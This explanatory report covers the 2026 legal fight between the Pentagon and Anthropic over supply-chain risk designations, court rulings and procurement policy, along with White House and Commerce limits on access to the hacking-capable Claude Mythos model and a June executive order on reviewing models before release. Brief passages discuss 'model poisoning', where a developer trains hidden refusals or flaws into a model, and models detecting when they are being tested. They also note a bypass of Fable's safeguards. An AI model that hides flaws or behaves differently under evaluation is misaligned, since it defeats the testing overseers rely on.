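At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its invoices. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban on commercial activity.

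Michael justified the designation afterwards, in a four-page memo written on March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received a letter about it on March 4 but did not get the determination itself until March 19. Anthropic explained in its appeal brief that there were two designations because Hegseth had used two laws. Both laws let the government exclude a supplier from contracts and from other contractors' supply chains. Lawfare knew of only one earlier public use of either law. The Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended in early September.

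Civilian agencies moved faster. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the Treasury and the State Department began cutting ties. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had spent more than a year working with Anthropic on nuclear risks, sent the company stop-work orders. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, and more than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that a lasting ban would cost it at least half its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

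Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On March 26 Judge Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and one of the designations while the case continued. She had no jurisdiction over the other designation, and on April 8 the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend it. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), but they gave more weight to the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during an active military conflict. Since then the government-wide ban has remained blocked, while the Pentagon's own exclusion has stayed in force.

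It is unclear whether Anthropic's existing contracts were canceled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic. But in the California case, government lawyers argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

### The deal OpenAI made

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it had accepted use for all lawful purposes, but that the deal still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It also said it would keep its own safeguards running. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei described the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater".

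By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon gave it much of what Anthropic had asked for, in wording that deferred to existing law. Amodei argued that those protections would do little in practice. Having a replacement ready made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic, but harder to explain why it needed to do more than that. Google, xAI and any other developer signing a new AI contract with the Pentagon face the same "any lawful use" clause under Hegseth's January instruction.

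### The Pentagon's case

Soldiers have to know that their equipment will work, and a supplier that retains some control over its lawful uses might withhold it when they need it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, stressed the uncertainty this creates for military operations. Another argument is that decisions about lawful military uses should rest with the president, whom voters elect to command the military, rather than with Anthropic's executives.

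Michael's account of a December 4 meeting is probably the most useful evidence for this view. He said Anthropic's leaders were willing to consider exceptions to their two limits, but the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. No commander would want to do that in the middle of an attack. However, this offer would have loosened the existing limits, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for control over operations beyond its usage policy.

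On March 17 Michael told the court on the Pentagon's behalf that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off and discussed only the risk from updates.

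The government's argument about updates is stronger. A running model doesn't change, but the Pentagon will eventually want a newer one, and Anthropic could train hidden refusals or flaws into it. The government's lawyers called this "model poisoning". Lin answered that the Pentagon and cloud companies test every new Claude model before using it, and that the government had offered no evidence that this testing would fail. She may have trusted the tests too much. As Rosen and Covino noted about CAISI's evaluations, models increasingly show signs of detecting when they are being tested, and a developer would know better than most how to hide a flaw.

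But every developer could do this, including the ones the Pentagon now prefers. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its case against Anthropic in particular was essentially that it did not trust the company.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argues that a seller can set terms and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

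Canceling a contract deals well with the Pentagon's own purchases but less well with its contractors, many of which build Claude into products they sell to the military. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could handle the contractors, and cited a rule against large subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But that rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include much of what Anthropic sells. The Pentagon therefore had a plausible reason to want something stronger than cancellation, although Michael never mentioned subcontractors in his memo.

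Anthropic also argues that the government punished it for speaking publicly. The two limits had been in place for about two years, while the Pentagon gave the company security clearances and praised its product. Nobody in the government had recorded a concern about its supply chain until the dispute became public. The punishment came the day after Amodei publicly refused, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

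### The California ruling

On August 27 Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had violated due process by punishing the company without first giving it notice and a chance to respond.

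The designation before Lin rested on section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on Pentagon networks through their suppliers. The section covers the risk that "an adversary" will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as a law about covert acts. Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms, and its stubbornness did not make it an adversary.

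The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Section 3252 required Hegseth to decide that less drastic measures weren't reasonably available and to explain this to Congress. The six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any such measures. Department rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead while he was negotiating the contract.

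Lin thought the stated reasons were a pretext. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security. The threat is weaker evidence than she suggests, because a military can depend on a tool and still distrust its maker. It is much harder to reconcile the stated reasons with an email Michael sent Amodei on March 4, which described the two sides as "very close" to a deal two days after Michael had written that Anthropic posed an "unacceptable national security threat".

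Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### The appeals ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on section 4713 of the public contracts code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its function to the user. He assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

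Bot Mutiny also reported that when Anthropic presented evidence that it had no remote off switch, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions "trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a clean break over less drastic measures because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

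Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" covers only deliberate subversion and deceit, because the law lists it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress meant the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

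Henderson's reading seems to fit Anthropic's conduct better. All developers shape their models through training, so under the majority's definition a secretary could find the same risk in almost any developer, and the main protection left would be the secretary's own judgment. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. But the majority has one solid textual point, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary".

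### How two courts reached opposite results

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement. Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under the 2018 law. Before the appeals ruling, the government argued that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit agreed that they were separate and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

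| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Key verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the wording of the statutes can't explain. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The courts were reviewing somewhat different acts. Lin was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which referred to arrogance and a "woke company", while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal decision under the 2018 law.

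Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 is good evidence for the majority, because it tied the designation to the contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused it. But it also undercuts the Pentagon's claim about security, since a company able to secretly sabotage its models could do so as easily after signing. The Pentagon's lawyers said in the California case that they feared secret changes regardless of the department's contractual rights, and Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation. Relying on the refused term to answer the speech claim therefore makes the designation look less like a response to possible sabotage.

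On due process, Lin saw no emergency, since the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. The majority thought the need to move quickly justified hearing from Anthropic afterwards. It added that any mistake over advance notice was harmless, because the company had since asked Hegseth to reconsider and he had refused on June 3. This last argument isn't very convincing. Hegseth had already publicly called his decision "final", so his later refusal is weak evidence of what a fair hearing beforehand would have achieved.

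### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's decision, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

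The D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse (2026) reviewed the court's record on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch, and thought the full court would probably rehear this one too. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling.

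Until a court rules otherwise, the section 4713 designation is in force but the section 3252 designation is not. If the appeals ruling stands, a future secretary would have little reason to use the narrower law, and Anthropic's victory in California would protect other companies less than it first appeared to.

### NSPM-11 and the next contracts

Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on military and intelligence AI, on June 5, two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider. The memorandum turns much of the Pentagon's position into instructions for future contracts. Under Section 2(c), agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system without the government's approval.

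Read literally, section 2(c) is about technical control. A usage policy like Anthropic's doesn't enable a company to disable anything, and Anthropic had already shown that it couldn't shut off or alter Claude on the Pentagon's systems. The approval requirement also addresses much of the problem with updates. The Pentagon could have offered Anthropic a similar clause in February. The clause would not have stopped a developer determined to deceive the government, but it would have addressed honest changes without the Pentagon having to label the company a security risk.

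Section 3(b) directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policies in section 2. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can end a contract "for default or for convenience". An agency that ends a contract for convenience generally pays for the work already done. Default means that the contractor failed to perform, and termination on that ground can leave the contractor owing money and damage its chances of winning other contracts.

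Section 3(b) is milder than a supply-chain designation because it ends a company's own contracts without ordering other contractors to stop using its products. The word "repeatedly" also suggests that one refusal during a negotiation isn't enough to trigger it. But agencies don't need a court's permission to invoke Section 3(b), and a developer that depends on federal business may give in long before an agency ends a contract.

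NSPM-11 also affects what "any lawful use" means. It orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year. Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. A developer that accepts "any lawful use" therefore accepts future rules it hasn't seen, some of which the Pentagon will write. Anthropic had a similar worry about surveillance law.

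### The NSA's separate arrangement

The exclusion has not ended all of Anthropic's work with the military and intelligence agencies. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly has a classified contract with Anthropic on different terms. Lin cited news reports that the agency began deploying Claude Mythos around April, weeks after Hegseth signed the designation. She noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

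## The White House objection to wider access to Claude Mythos

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, other parts of the government were trying to get access to its newest model. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not make it generally available because it was too good at hacking. About three weeks later, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving the model to more organizations.

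### What Mythos Preview could do

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine.

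Anthropic picked these examples, but the flaws were real, since the maintainers of the three programs have patched them. Mythos also succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises with a hidden prize, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

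Anthropic couldn't make the model useless to attackers without making it useless to defenders, and it didn't yet have safeguards that could tell the two uses apart well enough. So it gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let a limited group of organizations use the model to search for vulnerabilities in their own software and the open-source code they relied on. The group included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

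*Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson, Bloomberg) reports that a few unauthorized users in a private online forum got into Mythos despite the limits on the day Anthropic announced the program.

### The agencies that wanted it

Federal agencies began asking whether they could use Mythos despite the supply-chain risk designation. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies for the president, replied by email that it was looking into this, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The model could show the Energy Department and the Treasury, which help protect the power grid and the financial system, where companies and local governments were vulnerable. One official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. Another accused the company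 of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government.

Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the NSA was already using the model, although it was unclear how. AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026) describes the NSA as looking for flaws in Microsoft products and other widely used software. Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, could look for the same flaws, but it would want to fix them, while the NSA might sometimes prefer to keep one for spying on foreign systems. Particle News' *Anthropic expands Glasswing and places engineers inside NSA*, citing the Financial Times, reported that about six Anthropic engineers later went to work at the NSA to help it use Mythos. The NSA declined to confirm whether the engineers had any role in live offensive missions.

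In April, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and both sides called the meeting productive. By April 29 the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and bring in Mythos. One source told Axios the effort was a way to "save face and bring em back in" (*Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*, 2026).

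### The objection

On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organizations to the 50 or so that already had Mythos. An administration official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg that night.

AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) summarized the two reasons the Journal's sources gave for the objection. Officials worried about security, because more users meant more chances for misuse. They also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the government's use. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was among those who thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had recently made deals with Amazon, Google and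 Broadcom for more computing power, but it would take time to arrive.

Anthropic at first declined to comment. A spokesperson then told Axios in a statement for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in."

The administration was divided over how dangerous Mythos was. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted on the website SarkariForms, reports that Vice President Vance told the heads of the big AI companies on an April call that models like Mythos could bring down small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Sacks said on a podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat" and that he didn't think it was one. The White House put Sean Cairncross, the national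 cyber director, in charge of its response, and his efforts to control access to the model annoyed officials who wanted more say.

Vance's worry was a reason to keep Mythos away from anyone careless, but it could also support wider access. Some of the organizations waiting for the model manage critical digital infrastructure, and they could have used it to find their weak points before an attacker did.

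### Why more users can slow the others

A model runs on data center chips that can handle many requests at once, but with too many, each request runs more slowly or has to wait. Scanning a large program for flaws takes an especially large amount of computing power, because the model may spend hours reading code, trying out ideas and testing exploits. A developer can't add much capacity quickly, since it has to buy or rent chips and find data centers with enough power to run them. The chips it already has must both serve customers and train the next model, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) pointed out.

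Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that Anthropic has set aside enough chips to run 120 Mythos scans at full speed, and that each organization, including one government agency, runs two scans at busy times.

| | 50 organizations | 120 organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Scans running at once | 100 | 240 |
| Scans the chips can run at full speed | 120 | 120 |
| Speed of each scan | Full | Half |
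| Time for a ten-hour scan | 10 hours | 20 hours |

The agency's scans now take twice as long, although it is doing nothing differently. Anthropic could restore their full speed by reserving two of the 120 places for the agency. The other 119 organizations would then run 238 scans in 118 places, and a ten-hour scan would take them about 20 hours and 10 minutes instead of 20 hours.

If the agency were running 60 scans at once, a reservation would take half the places, and the other organizations' ten-hour scans would take almost 40 hours. So the concern about computing power depends a lot on how heavily the government was using Mythos, which neither the White House nor Anthropic has disclosed.

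Total computing capacity is fixed in the short run, but Anthropic could also have moved chips to Mythos from its consumer products or from training. Giving 70 more organizations access might then have slowed Claude's responses for consumers without affecting the NSA.

### How good the two reasons were

The best evidence for the White House's argument about compute came from Anthropic. When it announced its Amazon deal on April 20, nine days before the objection became public, the company admitted that its growth had put an "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure and had hurt reliability, especially at peak hours. It expected meaningful new capacity within three months and nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year. The Next Web also reported that Anthropic was considering raising money partly to run Mythos at scale, which it would have less need to do if it had plenty of spare chips.

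But the customers Anthropic named as affected were those on its free, Pro, Max and Team plans, which are mostly for individuals and small groups. It did not name the large organizations in Glasswing. Even if Anthropic was short of compute overall, it could have had enough for 120 organizations if it gave them priority. And if the NSA ran its own copy of the model on separate classified computers, new commercial partners would not have slowed the agency's use of it.

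Anthropic then added about 150 organizations on June 2, roughly twice as many as the White House had objected to, and well before the three-month deadline for the Amazon capacity. Some new chips may have arrived by then, but the expansion still makes it hard to believe that 70 more organizations would have overwhelmed the company in May. The worry about compute was reasonable, but it was a poor reason to keep the organizations out, because Anthropic could probably have promised the government a share of its capacity.

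The risk of misuse was the better reason for the objection. Each new organization brings employees, passwords and contractors, any of which might let in an outsider. If each organization had a 1% chance of a leak in a given month (another invented number), the chance of at least one leak that month would be about 39% with 50 organizations and 70% with 120. The forum users had already shown that a leak could happen. In a later case, the White House said a foreign partner, a global telecom company, had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic revoked the partner's access, but a source close to Anthropic said it had always worked with the government on expanding access and had not needed a threat to act.

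However, keeping an organization out leaves its software less well defended. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported that by June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered highly or critically severe. Anthropic also expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, so each month of delay shortened the head start. But by June the bottleneck for defenders had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. A short delay therefore probably did less harm than the number of flaws suggests, at least for organizations that depended on others for patches.

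The European Union was pressing Anthropic to let key European firms use Mythos. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether the White House was refusing out of concern for security, to punish the Europeans, or to keep their systems easier to hack. He had no evidence about the motive, but officials never published their reasons, which made such suspicions hard to answer.

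### A request without an order

The accounts differ on how firmly the White House spoke. The official cited by Bloomberg said that members of the administration had told Anthropic they didn't agree with the plan. The Journal wrote that officials had asked the company "to hold off". Mowshowitz called it an order. None of the accounts mentioned a statute, a formal letter or a penalty, and Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had any legal say in the matter.

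According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic complied anyway. It announced no expansion for almost five weeks. Anthropic had a lot to lose by refusing, because the White House was drafting guidance that could bring it back into federal agencies while the Pentagon was still trying to keep it out. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued more generally that the government can get much of the effect of a mandatory review by making cooperation a condition of selling to agencies. The prospect of federal business can't fully explain Anthropic's decision, since the company had given up a good deal of Pentagon business in February to keep its two limits. But adding customers more slowly was a much smaller concession, and Anthropic itself thought Mythos needed careful handling.

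Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of business, thought this delay did little harm but set a bad precedent. He argued that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favor well-connected companies. Officials could fairly defend a pause of a few weeks by saying that no formal process existed in April and that building one would have taken longer than the danger allowed. But Chilson is right about the precedent. A hospital supplier on Anthropic's list couldn't appeal the objection or find out which of the two reasons applied to it, and Anthropic couldn't tell what would satisfy the White House.

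### How the matter ended, and what happened to later models

The White House seems to have agreed to the expansion after negotiation, though it did not publicly withdraw its objection. On June 2, the day Trump signed EO 14409 on reviewing models before release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the 150 new organizations. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic said it had worked closely with its partners, the security industry and the US government for several weeks before the expansion.

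A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It offered Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, to everyone. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to get an export license before letting any foreign national use either version, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

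Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and officials said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws Fable had found in Amazon's test.

The April objection had less legal basis than the June order, for which Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients. Even the June order was open to question, because using a model over the internet doesn't move the model anywhere, and Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein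 (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face but thought it best fitted model weights, which never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Mythos. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked the power.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In April the White House had only objected to organizations that Anthropic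 proposed, but for a few days in June a cabinet secretary decided which organizations could use the model.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30 but reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, Cybersecurity News (2026) reported. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It also promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This promise partly addressed the concern officials had raised in April, though Anthropic did not say how large the allocation would be or whether it covered agencies' everyday use of Mythos.

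Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos more than to Fable. When it released Fable 5.1 to the public around the start of September, it limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On October 6 it widened access to Mythos through its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for whichever of three access levels suits their work. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into the level called Specialized Access.

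## The June 2026 executive order on reviewing models before release

When the White House objected in April 2026 to Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more organizations, neither side had a procedure to follow. The administration tried to create one with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. The order invites developers to let federal agencies examine models with strong hacking abilities before anyone else outside the company gets them. Officials finished the detailed rules by August but did not publish them, so most public information about the scheme comes from the order's text and from people who described the rules to reporters.

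### The signing that fell through

Officials from several departments spent weeks that spring negotiating an earlier version of the order, and they briefed the leading AI companies on it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. On May 20 the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

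Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised the president, had spoken to him shortly before. Sacks argued that the companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down, and that a voluntary system might become a licensing system. According to Fortune, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order at the last minute.

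Other explanations were less high-minded. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted one source as saying that Trump "just hates regulation". Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cited a Politico report that some of the top chief executives couldn't come and would have sent deputies.

The administration's supporters disagreed about the order. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had just urged Trump to go further and make testing mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order because he worried that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure. Neither man knew that Trump would postpone it, according to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026).

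### What changed between the draft and the order

Twelve days later Trump signed a version that Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described as narrower than the earlier one. One of its sources credited Sacks with shortening the testing window, keeping the scheme voluntary and limiting it to advanced models. But the leaked May draft, which Gizmodo printed in full, was already voluntary and limited to covered frontier models. It also contained the signed order's clause against mandatory licensing, word for word. Sacks may have won those points earlier in the negotiations, or he may have defended them against officials who wanted a mandatory scheme.

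Officials' main change to the draft's section on frontier models was to shorten the period of government access from 90 days to 30. They also added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult, which had mentioned only the director of NIST, who works under the secretary.

The shorter window means less delay for companies that take part, which matters if their rivals don't. It makes less difference to the testers' workload than one might expect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed to a recent period when developers released six models in three months. At that rate, with 90-day reviews, the government would have about six models to examine at any time. With 30-day reviews it would have about two:

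6 models ÷ 90 days × 30 days = 2 models

A team of 30 people could spend about 450 person-days on each model whether it split up among six models for 90 days or between two for 30 days. But the shorter window leaves less time for steps that more staff can't speed up, such as waiting for a company to fix a flaw and then retesting the model.

### How section 3 works

The order's third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to consult the president's science adviser, the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director) and the commerce secretary (through NIST).

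Under section 3(a), these agencies must first develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon. Neither NIST nor CAISI is among those listed. Since the threshold is secret, a developer may not know during training whether its next model will exceed it. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and under section 3(b) a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.

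If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it. The terms have to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks or theft by government insiders. News reports differ on when this access happens. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies have up to 30 days to submit models before their public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also described previews before public release.

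In the order's Federal Register text, the White House wrote that access lasts for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore come before release to partners, and public release comes later. The Congressional Research Service read the final order the same way. The May draft had the same wording, but with 90 days.

| Stage | Who has the model outside the company | Length under the order |
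|---|---|---|
| Government access | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days |
| Early access | Agencies and trusted partners | No limit |
| General release | Everyone the developer chooses | No limit |

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on September 1 and to the public on October 13. Under the order, the government could get the model as early as August 2. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government would get it on September 13, twelve days after the partners. The order is unclear about what happens when a developer releases a model to the public without giving it to partners first. The agencies may have addressed this in the unpublished rules.

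The thirty-day period is also a maximum, so a developer could offer only a week. The period depends on the developer's release plans, so the government can't extend it by working slowly. Section 3 does not require the agencies to reach a verdict or the developer to fix any problems they find.

The developer and the government then work together to choose the trusted partners. These organizations get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure or, more vaguely, to promote "secure innovation". The order has no criteria for choosing them and no rule for settling disagreements, so it is unclear whether it would have resolved the April dispute over Mythos, in which Anthropic wanted about 70 more organizations to have access, which the White House opposed.

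Finally, section 3(c) bars officials from using section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but it doesn't ban such requirements altogether. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2 is mostly about defending computer systems. It gave the Treasury 30 days, until July 2, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, the national cyber director and willing companies. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and help decide which to fix first and how to distribute the patches.

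Coordination is useful because many organizations use the same software. If ten companies scan a widely used program and each finds the same 100 flaws, the program's volunteer maintainers could receive 1,000 reports and spend most of their time sorting out duplicates. A clearinghouse could send them 100 reports, with the most dangerous flaws listed first. The experience with Mythos showed that, by June, defenders were already finding flaws faster than they could check and patch them.

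Frazier and Rozenshtein couldn't see why the Treasury should run the clearinghouse when CISA and NIST know more about software flaws, and suggested that Bessent's influence over AI policy might be the reason. A better argument for choosing the Treasury is that banks are attractive targets and already deal with it. But the clearinghouse is also supposed to help industries that don't deal with the Treasury.

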